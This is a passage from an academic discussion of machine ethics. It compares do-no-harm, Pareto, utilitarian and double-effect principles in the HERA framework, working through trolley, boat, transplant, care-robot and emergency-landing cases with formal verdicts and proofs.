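The robot in this example can only kill or bake. If it could also do nothing, without bad consequences, doing nothing would dominate both. Giving a robot a harmless option therefore removes some of the worst verdicts. This does not help when every option has bad consequences, as in most emergencies.

A similar problem arises when a large benefit comes with a small harm. Suppose one of the sailors strains his back while throwing the biggest person overboard, and the modeller assigns this a utility of −1. Nobody strains his back if the crew does nothing, so throwing the person overboard no longer dominates doing nothing, and the principle permits the crew to let everyone drown, including the sailor who would have strained his back. A lifeguard robot could likewise stay out of the water if a rescue would wear down its motors and someone had listed that as a bad consequence.

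The Pareto principle forbids fewer options as the model becomes more detailed. If two options differ in ten facts, and each fact is independently and equally likely to favour either option, the chance that all ten favour the same one is 1 in 512. One remedy is to give trivial facts a utility of zero, but someone then has to decide which facts are trivial, so the sizes of the utilities still matter.

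### How the description affects the verdict

The boat verdict depends on treating the death of the biggest person as the same fact under both options. Suppose the modeller replaces *big dies* with two facts:

- *dies thrown* := *throw*
- *dies sinking* := *sinks*

Each has a utility of −1, and its negation has a utility of +1. Throwing now has a bad consequence, *dies thrown*, that doing nothing avoids, so neither option dominates and the crew may leave everyone aboard. Yet the situation is the same, since the person still dies either way and the other three still live only if the crew throws the person overboard. The utilitarian comparison is also unchanged, because throwing is ahead by 6 both before the split (2 to −4) and after it (3 to −3).

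Merging facts has the opposite effect. The trolley case could be described with the facts *someone dies*, which is true whatever the bystander does, and *at least five die*, which is true only if the bystander does not throw the switch. If both are bad, throwing the switch dominates, so the bystander must throw it.

A modeller could prevent such changes with a rule, such as using exactly one fact for each person's death. This would keep the verdict in the boat case and rule out the fact *someone dies*. But the rule is as much moral as technical, because a person who thinks that being thrown into the sea by one's shipmates is worse than drowning with them has a reason to represent the two deaths by different facts. The modeller has to decide whether that difference matters before applying the principle.

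### Impartiality between persons

Once each person's death is treated as a separate fact, the Pareto principle permits the bystander to save either the one or the five. In 1977 the philosopher John Taurek defended the similar view that someone who can save only one of two groups has no duty to choose the larger. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, points out that this view still forbids some choices. A rescuer may save Al and leave Bob and Cait to die, but may not save Bob alone when Cait could also be saved without making anyone worse off. The Pareto principle gives the same answers. Muñoz compares Taurek's view to a unanimous vote, in which every person has a veto.

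Frances Kamm and Iwao Hirose tried to show that a duty to save the larger group follows without adding up people's welfare. Brooks (2002), in *Saving the Greatest Number*, sets out Hirose's version, which compares three outcomes for persons A, B and C:

- X: A lives, and B and C die.
- Y: B lives, and A and C die.
- Z: B and C live, and A dies.

X and Y differ only in who survives, so if people matter equally, the two outcomes are equally good. Z is better than Y because it is better for C and worse for nobody. Therefore Z is better than X, and the rescuer should save two people instead of one.

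This combination of impartiality and Pareto dominance is called *Suppes-Sen dominance*, after the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who studied such rules in *Some Formal Models of Grading Principles* (1966), and the economist Amartya Sen. Option w Suppes-Sen dominates option v if the people in v can swap places so that w is then better for someone and worse for no one. An easier way to check this is to list how well off people are under each option, from worst to best, and compare the lists position by position. Saposnik (1983), in *On evaluating income distributions*, shows that this comparison by rank is equivalent to the Suppes-Sen rule for the distributions a society can attain.

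The rule settles the trolley case, provided that the model contains all six people separately. Call the person on the sidetrack *a* and the others *b1* to *b5*. The equations are *a dies* := *switch* and, for each of the five, *bi dies* := ¬*switch*. With 1 for living and 0 for dying, the outcomes are:

| | a | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 | b5 | From worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
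| Leave the switch | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |

If *a* and *b1* swap places in the second row, *b1* is the only survivor. Compared with that outcome, throwing the switch is better for four people and worse for none. It therefore Suppes-Sen dominates leaving the switch alone, and the bystander must throw it. HERA's original model cannot produce this result because it represents the five deaths as one fact, so none of those five people can be swapped with the person on the sidetrack.

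When only lives are at stake, the Suppes-Sen rule amounts to counting survivors, but it does not add small losses together to outweigh a large one. Mendola (2015), reviewing Hirose's book *Moral Aggregation*, describes T. M. Scanlon's example of Jones, who is trapped under machinery during a World Cup broadcast. Rescuing him at once would cut off the broadcast for millions of viewers, and leaving him would mean another hour of agony. With enough viewers, a utilitarian sum may favour leaving him. The Suppes-Sen rule never requires this, because the worst-off person is worse off if Jones stays trapped, however many people enjoy the match.

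### Objections to swapping people

Brooks objects that Hirose's argument cannot use Y, the outcome in which only B is saved, because B and C are in the same boat and the rescuer cannot save B alone. This would be a good objection if Y had to be an option for the rescuer, but Hirose uses Y only to compare how good X and Z are. People can judge an outcome without being able to produce it.

However, the ordinary Pareto principle does depend on which outcomes are available. If the bystander could arrange for *b1* alone to die, that outcome would dominate the death of all five, and the principle would forbid leaving the switch alone even without swapping anyone. More generally, according to Saposnik, a Pareto-efficient option is guaranteed to pass the comparison by rank only if the set of attainable distributions is suitably symmetric. The railway case lacks this symmetry because the bystander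 can choose only between two fixed groups.

In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka gives an example in which whether an act is permissible depends on the other options. Three people, A, B and C, will die without a drug, and the rescuer can save any two of them by mixing it with a herb. Saving A alone is then wrong, because the rescuer could save B as well. But if the rescuer can no longer save A together with anyone else, the choice is between saving A alone and saving B and C. On a view like Taurek's, saving A alone becomes permissible. Otsuka finds this surprising but not contradictory, because the reason against saving A alone was that the rescuer could have saved someone else as well. The Pareto principle can be defended in the same way.

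Otsuka thinks that a different combination of views does lead to a contradiction. A person who refuses to add up claims but always favours the larger of two individual benefits can end up with circular preferences. In his example, there are three pills and four patients. Three of the patients would each regain two limbs from one pill and nothing more from extra pills, while the fourth regains one limb per pill. This person prefers giving one pill to each of the first three patients over diverting one to the fourth, since two limbs are better than one, and the same reasoning counts against diverting the second and the third. But if the fourth patient gets all three pills, he regains three limbs, more than any of the others could, so the person also prefers giving him all three over giving one to each of the others.

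The Pareto principle cannot go round in a circle, because dominance always raises the score used in the earlier proof. It permits all four ways of distributing the pills. The Suppes-Sen rule is also free of circles, and it narrows the choice. From worst to best, the numbers of restored limbs are:

- no pills to the fourth patient: 0, 2, 2, 2
- one pill: 0, 1, 2, 2
- two pills: 0, 0, 2, 2
- three pills: 0, 0, 0, 3

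The first distribution dominates the second and third but not the last, where one patient regains three limbs. The rule therefore permits giving the fourth patient either no pills or all of them.

*Against Hirose's Argument for Saving the Greater Number* (Lee, 2016) raises a more serious problem. In Lee's view, Pareto comparisons are attractive because no change counts as good under them if it requires someone to make a sacrifice. This is no longer true once people can swap places. The person on the sidetrack dies, and is not compensated by the fact that someone else would have died in an imaginary outcome. Lee also asks why impartiality should settle the comparison between X and Y when neither is better by Pareto dominance alone. Getting a definite answer is not enough of a reason, just as an admissions committee that cannot choose between two superb singers should not let a karaoke machine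 decide.

Lee is right that swapping changes the principle. The ordinary version forbids an option only if every weighing rules it out, while the Suppes-Sen version forbids it if every weighing that treats people alike rules it out, even if other weighings would allow it. A designer may accept this, because leaving the switch is better only if one stranger is given more weight than five, and a robot should not favour one stranger like that. Taurek's defenders would answer that they do not value anyone more highly, because they refuse to put different people's losses on a single scale.

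Muñoz develops this answer. Hirose's argument assumes that one life can replace another in any comparison, as equal heights can. If Fred and Gina are equally tall and Helen is taller than Fred, Helen must also be taller than Gina. But two deaths may be *on a par*, meaning that neither is worse although they are bad in different ways, because each is a loss to a different person. Saving Bob and Cait is then better than saving Bob alone, but need not be better than saving Al. Muñoz finds Taurek's conclusion close to incredible, but he doubts that any argument from neutral premises can refute it. People who accept his point can still favour the larger group for other reasons. Henning's *Numbers without aggregation* starts from the idea that everyone affected has a claim to a say in the rescue.

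### Sore throats and colds

Swapping people also gives trivial benefits too much influence. In Kamm's Sore Throat Case, a rescuer can save A, or save B and also cure C's sore throat. If A and B swap places in the first option, the second is better for C and worse for nobody, so the Suppes-Sen rule requires the rescuer to let A die. Kamm and Hirose both think the rescuer should toss a coin. Under the ordinary Pareto principle, by contrast, a trivial harm such as the strained back can prevent a verdict.

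They disagree about why the sore throat should not determine the choice. As Mendola reports, Kamm considers it irrelevant next to a life. Hirose thinks it counts, but less than the unfairness of denying A an equal chance, and that millions of sore throats might outweigh that unfairness. Bourguignon and Mossé, in *How to Count Sore Throats*, also appeal to fairness, but hold that no number of sore throats can outweigh A's loss of a 50% chance of living. To apply any of these views, the robot must know how large the benefits are, as well as who gets them.

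The same information is missing when people's losses are of different kinds. Lee imagines that A will drown without help and will have a bad cold even if rescued. B and C can swim to safety but will catch equally bad colds unless someone picks them up. The rescuer can save A, leaving all three with colds, or pick up B and C, leaving A dead and the other two well. Neither option dominates, even if we swap people, because from worst to best the first gives cold, cold, cold and the second gives dead, well, well. So even with impartiality added, the principle permits a rescuer to let A drown to spare two people a cold.

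## Utilitarian and double-effect rivals, and the question of consequentialism

A utilitarian would tell Lee's rescuer to save A, because one death is far worse than two colds. In the trolley case, a utilitarian would throw the switch to save the larger number of people. Do-no-harm forbids throwing the switch and the Pareto principle permits leaving it alone, however many people are on the main track. Utilitarians would object that this ignores the number of deaths, which they consider most important.

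### The utilitarian principle

In symbols, the utilitarian principle permits an option w if and only if U(w) ≥ U(v) for every available option v, where U(w) is the sum of the utilities of all the consequences that hold in w. The totals for the running cases are:

- **Trolley:** throwing the switch gives −1 + 5 = 4, and leaving it gives 1 − 5 = −4.
- **Boat:** throwing the biggest person overboard gives −1 + 3 = 2, and leaving everyone aboard gives −1 − 3 = −4.
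- **Lying:** lying gives −1 + 5 = 4, and not lying gives −5.

The principle therefore requires the agent to act in all three cases. When the number of options is finite, at least one has the highest total, so the principle always permits something. If several options tie, it permits all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives a slightly stricter definition, in which a right act must have a *greater* total than any alternative. Taken literally, that would make it wrong to rescue either of the two swimmers at the pier, since the two rescues are equally good.

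Classic utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick counted only pleasure and pain. HERA lets the modeller give a value to anything, so Mr Smith's false belief counts against the lie even if it never upsets him. The result also depends on whether the modeller gives a value to the absence of a good. Health has a utility of +5 and ill health −5, so Mr Smith's recovery improves the total by 10. The principle therefore permits the lie unless the false belief is worse than −10. If ill health had a utility of zero, the limit would be −5.

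### The case for adding up

Utilitarians defend adding up benefits across people as a way of treating them equally. They argue that a benefit to one person matters as much as a similar benefit to anyone else, so each of the five people on the main track has as strong a claim to be saved as the person on the sidetrack. On this view, allowing a bystander to leave the switch alone allows them to act as if four of those claims made no difference.

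Utilitarians also reject the distinction between doing and allowing harm, on which do-no-harm relies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* discusses an example by James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Do-no-harm forbids only what Smith does, but Rachels thinks that Jones behaves just as badly, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

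Warren Quinn replied that two unjustified acts can be equally bad even if one would have been much harder to justify. The police need less reason to enter someone's home than an ordinary citizen does, yet an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse. Similarly, killing may need a much stronger justification than letting die, even though Smith and Jones, who have no justification, are equally wicked. This is a good answer to Rachels, but it does not defend do-no-harm, because that principle forbids causing harm whatever the justification and permits letting a child drown without any.

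The standard objection to the utilitarian principle is a case called Transplant. Five patients each need a different organ, and a surgeon could save them all by cutting up a healthy person who is in hospital for routine tests. As in the trolley case, one person would die and five would live, so the principle requires the surgeon to kill. Some utilitarians accept this. They argue that moral intuitions evolved for normal situations and are unreliable in a story where the killing stays secret and the surgeon is sure all five will recover.

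Most utilitarians also say that their principle is a standard of rightness, not a method for making decisions. People who tried to calculate utilities before each action would often get them wrong. A utilitarian could therefore support building do-no-harm into a robot, if such robots did more good than robots that add up utilities. HERA, by contrast, uses the sum of utilities to make decisions.

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, give an example of what can go wrong when a machine maximises expected utility. A hospital robot has enough power to resuscitate the patient in front of it, but not to return to its charging station afterwards. If other patients are likely to need resuscitation later, expected utility may be higher if the robot lets this patient die and recharges. They argue that the robot should not do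 this, partly because people would not trust a robot that turned away from a dying patient. They conclude that designers need explicit prohibitions as well as utilities. A utilitarian can answer that a loss of trust is a bad consequence and should be counted with the others. Baum and colleagues accept this for a machine that is a full moral agent and takes such effects into account, but they deny that autonomous systems are agents of that kind.

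### The principle of double effect

Supporters of double effect object that adding up utilities ignores whether a harm is a side effect or a means. In the model of the footbridge case by Lindner and colleagues, pushing the big man gives a total of −1 + 5 = 4 and leaving him on the bridge gives 1 − 5 = −4, exactly as in the trolley case. The utilitarian principle therefore treats the two cases alike, and so does the Pareto principle, because the good and bad facts also match. Do-no-harm forbids both throwing the switch and pushing the man, yet many people think that a bystander may throw the switch but not push the man. The double-effect explanation is that the big man's death is the means of saving the five, whereas the death of the person on the sidetrack is a side effect.

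According to PhilPapers' *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine is usually traced to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *Principle of Double Effect* gives the modern example of someone who sells a life-saving medicine to millions of people, foreseeing that a few will die of rare allergic reactions. Tolerating those deaths as a side effect can be right, but intending them would be seriously wrong. Double effect can thus permit a vaccination programme that do-no-harm forbids.

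Philosophers normally list four conditions. HERA has five, because it splits the condition about intentions in two. An action is permissible if and only if:

1. The action itself is good or neutral, so its utility is at least zero.
2. The agent intends nothing bad, so no intended fact has a utility below zero.
3. The agent intends something good, so at least one intended consequence has a utility above zero.
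4. Nothing bad is a means to something good, so no bad consequence of the action is a but-for cause of a good one.
5. The good outweighs the bad, so the utilities of everything the action causes add up to more than zero.

Throwing the switch meets all five conditions of double effect. The lie to Mr Smith fails only the fourth. Lying has a utility of zero in itself, the robot intends Mr Smith's health and nothing bad, and the effects add up to −1 + 5 = 4. But Mr Smith would not become healthy without the false belief, so a bad consequence is a means to a good one, and double effect forbids the lie.

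If the modeller moves the −1 from the false belief to the action *lie*, the lie fails the first condition instead. Double effect therefore forbids the lie either way, but the change alters the verdicts of both do-no-harm and the Pareto principle.

The boat case also seems to violate the fourth condition, since the crew drowns one person to save three. Lindner and colleagues answer that the throw is not a but-for cause of the death. But the condition concerns whether the death causes the rescue, not what causes the death. The other three live because the boat is lighter, and it would still float if the person somehow survived in the water, so the death does not cause the rescue.

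A bystander on the footbridge could use the same excuse and say that only the big man's body has to be on the track, and that his death is not needed. Philosophers call this the *problem of closeness*. The model by Lindner and colleagues avoids it by using a single fact, *dead on track*, for both the man's position and his death. Suppose the modeller separates them:

- *on track* := *push*
- *dies* := *on track*
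- *five die* := ¬*on track*

An intervention that keeps the man alive now leaves him on the track, so the five still live. His death is therefore no longer a means of saving them, and the push fails only the first condition, because Lindner and colleagues give the push itself a utility of −1. The modeller could also give *on track* a negative utility, but would then be making much of the moral judgment that the program is meant to make.

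### Differences from the traditional doctrine

Traditional double effect is about grave harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes a general prohibition on causing an innocent person's death for the sake of a good end, which Catholic applications treat as absolute. HERA's fourth condition is also absolute, but it covers every fact with a negative utility. For example, if a care robot's alarm gets a patient to take her pills only by annoying her, and her annoyance has a utility of −1, the robot may not sound the alarm.

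The fourth condition also applies to benefits that the agent does not seek. If the person on the sidetrack has a nephew who will inherit a house, and the modeller counts the inheritance as good, the death causes something good and the bystander is not permitted to throw the switch. The later version for plans avoids this problem because it forbids a harm only if it is a means to one of the agent's goals.

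The fifth condition, on the other hand, is too lenient. Suppose a second lever would send the trolley onto an empty siding. HERA's double effect still permits the bystander to send the trolley towards the one person, because the effects still add up to 4 and no condition compares the action with its alternatives. The other three principles forbid this. Traditional statements of the doctrine often require the agent to take reasonable steps to avoid or reduce the harm, but HERA's version does not.

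The fifth condition can also forbid the lesser of two evils. When the robot in "Cake or Death" must either kill three people or bake an unwanted cake, double effect forbids both.

### Four principles, three cases

The table below adds do-no-harm to the verdicts in the 2017 HERA paper.

| Option | Do-no-harm | Pareto | Utilitarian | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
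| Leave the switch | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Not applicable |
| Throw the biggest person overboard | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Leave everyone on the boat | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not applicable |
| Lie to Mr Smith | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Do not lie | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Not applicable |

The paper is inconsistent about refraining. Its table marks refraining "not applicable" under double effect, on the grounds that refraining has no direct consequences to assess, but its text says that leaving the switch alone and not lying are permissible. Taken literally, the paper's definition of double effect forbids refraining. An agent that intends only to refrain intends no good consequence, and the effects of refraining add up to zero, so refraining fails the third and fifth conditions. Double effect would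 then forbid not lying as well as lying.

"Permissible" is the most sensible of the three answers, because double effect tests whether harm is justified, and an agent that causes no harm has nothing to justify. But that answer makes double effect as lenient towards bystanders as do-no-harm, since both would let the crew leave everyone on the boat.

Do-no-harm forbids throwing the switch, while double effect permits it. Most philosophers have thought it permissible, including Judith Jarvis Thomson, who introduced the version with a bystander. In 2008 she changed her mind. She imagined a bystander who could also turn the trolley onto himself, which few people would do. In her view, someone unwilling to sacrifice himself may not sacrifice a stranger instead, just as one may not steal a wallet to give the money to charity. She thought throwing the switch was wrong even when the bystander could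 not sacrifice himself. Fitzpatrick replied that no one can be morally required to make such an extreme sacrifice, but that the reasons for reducing the number of deaths remain. Do-no-harm's verdict on the trolley is therefore a minority view, but Thomson's argument is a serious defence of it.

### What makes a principle consequentialist

In their work on planning, Lindner and colleagues call do-no-harm principles consequentialist. Do-no-harm permits or forbids an action based on its consequences, while their deontological principle does so based on whether the action is bad in itself. On this definition, do-no-harm belongs with utilitarianism. Woodgate and Ajmeri also classify do-no-harm as consequentialist, along with double effect. Classifying double effect this way is hard to defend, because its first condition is the deontological principle and the next two are about intentions.

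Philosophers usually mean something more specific by "consequentialism". According to PhilPapers' *Varieties of Consequentialism*, consequentialists agree that the moral status of actions depends on how their outcomes rank, and on little else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism reports a dispute over whether depending only on consequences is enough to make a theory consequentialist. If it is, even the theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas is consequentialist.

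Many philosophers add that the ranking must be *agent-neutral*, meaning that an outcome is equally good from the agent's point of view and an observer's. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, describe simple consequentialism as agent-neutral and deontology as agent-relative. Nearly all opponents of consequentialism think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, which consequentialists typically deny.

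Frances Kamm has a version of the trolley case that isolates this last disagreement. There are five people on each track, so the bystander can only choose which five die. Kamm thinks the bystander clearly must not turn the trolley. Both options total zero, so the utilitarian principle permits either, and so does the Pareto principle because neither option dominates. Do-no-harm forbids turning the trolley because doing so causes five deaths. Double effect also forbids it, because the effects add up to −5 + 5 = 0 and the fifth condition requires more than zero.

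### One killing to prevent five

In a harder variant of Transplant, the five patients are dying because other people tried to murder them. If the surgeon cuts up the healthy person, there will be one killing instead of five. May the surgeon cause one harm to prevent five identical harms by others?

In the original case, a consequentialist could justify sparing the healthy person by counting a killing as worse than any other death. If a killing counts as −10 and any other death as −1, one killing is worse than five deaths from disease, which total −5. But if the five deaths are also killings, they total −50, so the surgeon must kill the healthy person.

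In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick used the term "utilitarianism of rights" for the view that people should minimize violations of rights, even if that means committing one violation to prevent five. He instead treated rights as *side constraints*, which limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing violations.

Do-no-harm works as a side constraint. HERA's models do not represent other agents, so the equations are *one dies* := *operate* and *five die* := ¬*operate*, as in the trolley case. The principle therefore forbids operating and permits the surgeon to let the five murders succeed.

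Consequentialists find such constraints puzzling, because if causing harm is so bad, it seems better to have less of it. Cummiskey (2020) explains in *Consequentialism* that if right action is whatever promotes the good, no action is wrong on principle alone. One reply is that the surgeon's task is to honour the value of life by not taking lives, not to promote it by every available means.

Samuel Scheffler argues that people who hold each other responsible must attach special importance to what they do, as opposed to what they allow. This argument is hard to apply to a robot that nobody regards as a responsible agent. Quinn's defence of the distinction between doing and allowing is easier to apply because it starts from the victim's right not to be harmed, and a patient can have that right whether the surgeon is a person or a machine.

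The Pareto principle permits the surgeon to operate or not, since operating saves five people but kills one who would otherwise live. Now suppose that the murderers have also poisoned the sixth person, who will certainly die but whose organs are still usable. The Pareto principle then requires the surgeon to kill this person, because doing so saves five people and nobody dies who would otherwise have lived. The principle applies in the same way whether the surgeon or a murderer does the killing.

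### Turning do-no-harm into a ranking

Some philosophers argue that any plausible moral theory can be rewritten as a form of consequentialism, which they call *consequentializing* it. They start from the theory's verdicts and rank the permissible options highest. For do-no-harm, one can give an option a value of 0 if the agent's action causes nothing bad and −1 if it does, and tell the agent to maximise this value. In the trolley case, leaving the switch scores 0 and throwing it scores −1, so the agent leaves it, as do-no-harm requires.

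This ranking is agent-relative. An observer may rank the world with the transplant higher because it contains fewer killings, while the surgeon ranks it lower because she commits one of them. Amartya Sen, John Broome and Douglas Portmore allow agent-relative values within consequentialism, so do-no-harm could count as consequentialist in their broad sense.

The ranking must also be specific to the action being judged. Suppose the surgeon herself poisoned the five patients yesterday. Operating today would reduce the number of people she kills from five to one, but do-no-harm still forbids it, because today's action would cause a death.

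The rewriting works only if some option causes no harm. If *sinks* := *refrain* in the boat case, do-no-harm forbids both options, but both score −1 in the ranking and tie for first place, so a maximising agent may choose either. Any complete ranking of finitely many options has this problem, because at least one option must rank first. Baum and colleagues likewise note that consequentialist theories normally leave no room for true moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. HERA avoids the problem because its refraining option is inert.

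Sosa (1993), in *Consequences of Consequentialism*, defends an idea of consequences so broad that almost any ethicist might accept the resulting theory, and suggests that this may be a virtue. But the label "consequentialist" then conveys very little. A hospital that bought a "consequentialist" robot would probably not expect it to let five people die when it could save them by harming one. It is clearer to call do-no-harm a deontological constraint on causing bad consequences. Lindner and colleagues are right that only consequences have value under the principle, but its verdicts also depend on who causes them.

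The Pareto principle is also consequentialist in the stricter sense. It depends only on which good and bad facts hold, so an observer who agrees with the agent about the facts and which are good or bad will reach the same verdict. It leaves many pairs of options unranked, but some consequentialists also hold that certain values are incomparable. A modeller can bring in agent-relative concerns by listing *the surgeon kills* as a bad consequence in its own right. Then, even if the sixth person is going to die anyway, refraining avoids a bad consequence of operating, and the principle no longer requires the surgeon to kill.

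## Using both principles together to permit and rank actions

Each principle permits an action that the other forbids. Do-no-harm lets the crew leave everyone on the sinking boat, and the Pareto principle lets the robot lie to Mr Smith. A designer might therefore require an action to satisfy both. One general reason to equip a robot with several principles, according to Lindner and colleagues, is that an action that satisfies more of them may be acceptable to more people. But requiring both could leave the robot with no permitted action, or with several and no way to choose between them.

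### Do-no-harm as a comparison with doing nothing

Because *refrain* appears in no equation, the but-for test always compares an action with doing nothing. An action *a* therefore causes a fact if and only if the fact holds when the agent performs *a* and would not hold if the agent did nothing.

Write B(a) for the bad consequences that hold when the agent performs *a*, and B(0) for those that hold when it does nothing. Do-no-harm permits *a* if and only if

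B(a) ⊆ B(0),

meaning that *a* has no bad consequence that doing nothing lacks. This matches the earlier verdicts, since throwing the biggest person overboard adds no death to those that follow from doing nothing, while throwing the switch adds one. This result and the proof in the next part follow from the definitions and do not come from the HERA papers.

The do-no-harm formula is the same as condition 2 of Pareto dominance when an action is compared with doing nothing. Do-no-harm is therefore half of a Pareto comparison, and it leaves out condition 1, which concerns good consequences. Suppose a patient is enjoying the radio, and the modeller gives the music a utility of +1 and silence a utility of zero. Do-no-harm permits a robot to switch the radio off, because this causes no bad consequence. The Pareto principle forbids it, because leaving the radio on is better in one respect and worse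 in none.

Do-no-harm does not check whether an action removes good consequences, but this makes no difference if the modeller gives every fact that matters and its negation values of opposite sign, as in the trolley and boat cases. In such a model, an action cannot take away someone's survival without adding a death. Do-no-harm then permits an action exactly when it dominates doing nothing or has the same good and bad consequences as doing nothing.

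Because do-no-harm compares each action with doing nothing, it also permits more as the situation gets worse. If everyone on the boat will otherwise drown, B(0) contains every death, and do-no-harm would permit the crew to throw all four people into the sea. The Pareto principle forbids this, because throwing only the biggest person overboard saves the other three.

### Why some option always satisfies both

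An option is *harmless* if do-no-harm permits it. If the agent can refrain and refraining is inert, some harmless option also satisfies the Pareto principle. The proof has three steps.

1. At least one option is harmless, because doing nothing causes nothing.
2. Whatever dominates a harmless option is itself harmless. If v dominates w, then B(v) ⊆ B(w). If w is harmless, then B(w) ⊆ B(0). Together these give B(v) ⊆ B(0).
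3. Take a harmless option with the highest score, counting good consequences minus bad ones as in the earlier proof for the Pareto principle. Any option that dominated it would be harmless by step 2 and would score higher, which is impossible, so both principles permit it.

In each of the three running cases, the two principles together permit only one option. The bystander must leave the switch alone, the crew must throw the biggest person overboard, and the robot must not lie. If the sidetrack were empty, the bystander would have to throw the switch. If two swimmers are drowning and a robot can reach only one, it must rescue one of them but may choose either. Together, the principles therefore impose a modest duty to rescue, which do-no-harm alone does not.

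However, it is as strict as do-no-harm about causing harm, so a surgeon still may not operate to save a dying patient.

The guarantee fails when no inert option exists, as in a moving car. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road. Carrying on will injure the pedestrian, swerving will injure a cyclist, and braking hard will bruise a passenger. If each injury has its own equation, such as *pedestrian injured* := *carry on*, all three actions cause harm and do-no-harm forbids them all. The but-for test compares each action with a state that no driver can choose, in which the car neither carries on nor swerves nor brakes.

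A modeller could restore the guarantee by treating the choice to carry on as inert and writing *pedestrian injured* := ¬*swerve* ∧ ¬*brake*. Do-no-harm would then require the car to hit the pedestrian, because braking causes a bruise. This is a good reason not to model an option as inert when none is.

Only step 1 of the proof needs the inert option. Without an inert option, steps 2 and 3 still find an option that satisfies both principles, as long as do-no-harm permits at least one. The proof assumes single actions and but-for causes. It can fail for plans of several actions or under other definitions of cause, as later sections discuss.

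### A patient in pain at night

The next example has more options. A care robot is looking after a patient who is in pain at night. It can wait, give a drug, call a nurse or adjust the pillow. The drug stops the pain and lets the patient sleep but causes nausea. The nurse's treatment stops the pain but keeps the patient awake. With a better pillow, the patient sleeps but is still in pain. The equations are:

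- *relief* := *drug* ∨ *nurse*
- *pain* := ¬*relief*
- *sleep* := *drug* ∨ *pillow*
- *nausea* := *drug*

Relief and sleep are good, pain and nausea are bad, and lying awake is neutral.

| Option | Good consequences | Bad consequences | Do-no-harm | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | None | *pain* | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Drug | *relief*, *sleep* | *nausea* | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Nurse | *relief* | None | Permitted | Permitted |
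| Pillow | *sleep* | *pain* | Permitted | Permitted |

Do-no-harm forbids only Drug, since nausea is the only bad consequence in the table that waiting avoids. The Pareto principle forbids only Wait, which both Nurse and Pillow dominate. Nothing dominates Drug, because only Drug provides both relief and sleep. Together, the two principles permit only Nurse and Pillow.

Dominance cannot rank Nurse and Pillow, because Nurse avoids the pain but Pillow lets the patient sleep. Most people would probably call the nurse because they judge that relief matters more than sleep, but the model contains only the signs of the utilities, so it cannot represent that judgment.

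Dominance is a *strict partial order*, which means that no option dominates itself, and that if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. The order is partial because some pairs of options are *incomparable*, meaning that neither dominates the other.

Incomparable options differ from equally good ones. If Nurse and Pillow were equally good, any small improvement to Pillow would make it better than Nurse. Suppose the robot can also bring a warm blanket when it adjusts the pillow. Pillow with a blanket dominates Pillow without one, but it is still incomparable with Nurse. A program that recorded both versions of Pillow as tied with Nurse would wrongly rank the two versions as equal.

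The distinction also affects what the robot should do next. Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon (2014) point out in *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features* that a random choice makes sense between equally attractive options but is unsatisfactory between incomparable ones, because either choice leaves a reason for regret. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a robot whose principles conflict could hesitate and ask people what they think is right. Here both principles permit the same two options but don't rank one above the other. Asking would be sensible in this case too, because the patient knows better than the robot whether sleep is worth the pain.

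If nobody is available to ask, the robot needs to know how important the consequences are.

### Ranking only the bad consequences

One approach is to rank bad consequences by gravity and ignore good ones. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) use such a ranking for an uncrewed aircraft. A designer ranks ethical principles, such as not harming people, by how serious it is to violate each. The designer may rank two principles as equal but must rank every pair. To compare two plans, the program finds the worst violation in each that the other avoids, and chooses the plan whose violation is less serious. If these violations are equally serious, it chooses the plan with fewer violations.

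In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe an aircraft that has to make an emergency landing and has four possible sites. Harming people is the most serious violation, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. Landing in an empty field violates no rule, landing on an empty public road or in a field with power lines puts property at risk, and the fourth site is a field with people in it. The researchers checked every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if it cannot use the empty field. The road and the field with power lines tie because landing at either violates only the rule about property, although the power lines also endanger objects on the ground, possibly including other aircraft.

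Nallur objects that the method assumes a single foreseen context and a single applicable plan. The objection about plans seems mistaken, since the landing example has four. The objection about context is more serious, because a fixed order of principles may not suit every situation in which the aircraft has to land.

Suppose that, for the care robot, leaving the patient in pain is a more serious violation than leaving the patient nauseous. Nurse ranks first because it violates nothing, Drug ranks second, and Wait and Pillow tie for third. Nurse would rank first however the two violations were ordered. But if the nurse is away, the robot gives the drug, which do-no-harm forbids. Dennis and colleagues define it as unethical to *allow or cause* a violation, so leaving the patient in pain counts against an action even if the robot didn't cause the pain.

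The tie between Wait and Pillow is a mistake, since Pillow adds sleep without adding any bad consequences. The ranking respects Pareto dominance for bad consequences, because a plan that avoids some of another's violations and adds none always ranks higher, but it ignores good consequences. A designer could break the tie by adding a principle that the patient should sleep. Nurse would then violate this principle and Drug would not, so the choice between them would depend on whether nausea is more serious than lost sleep.

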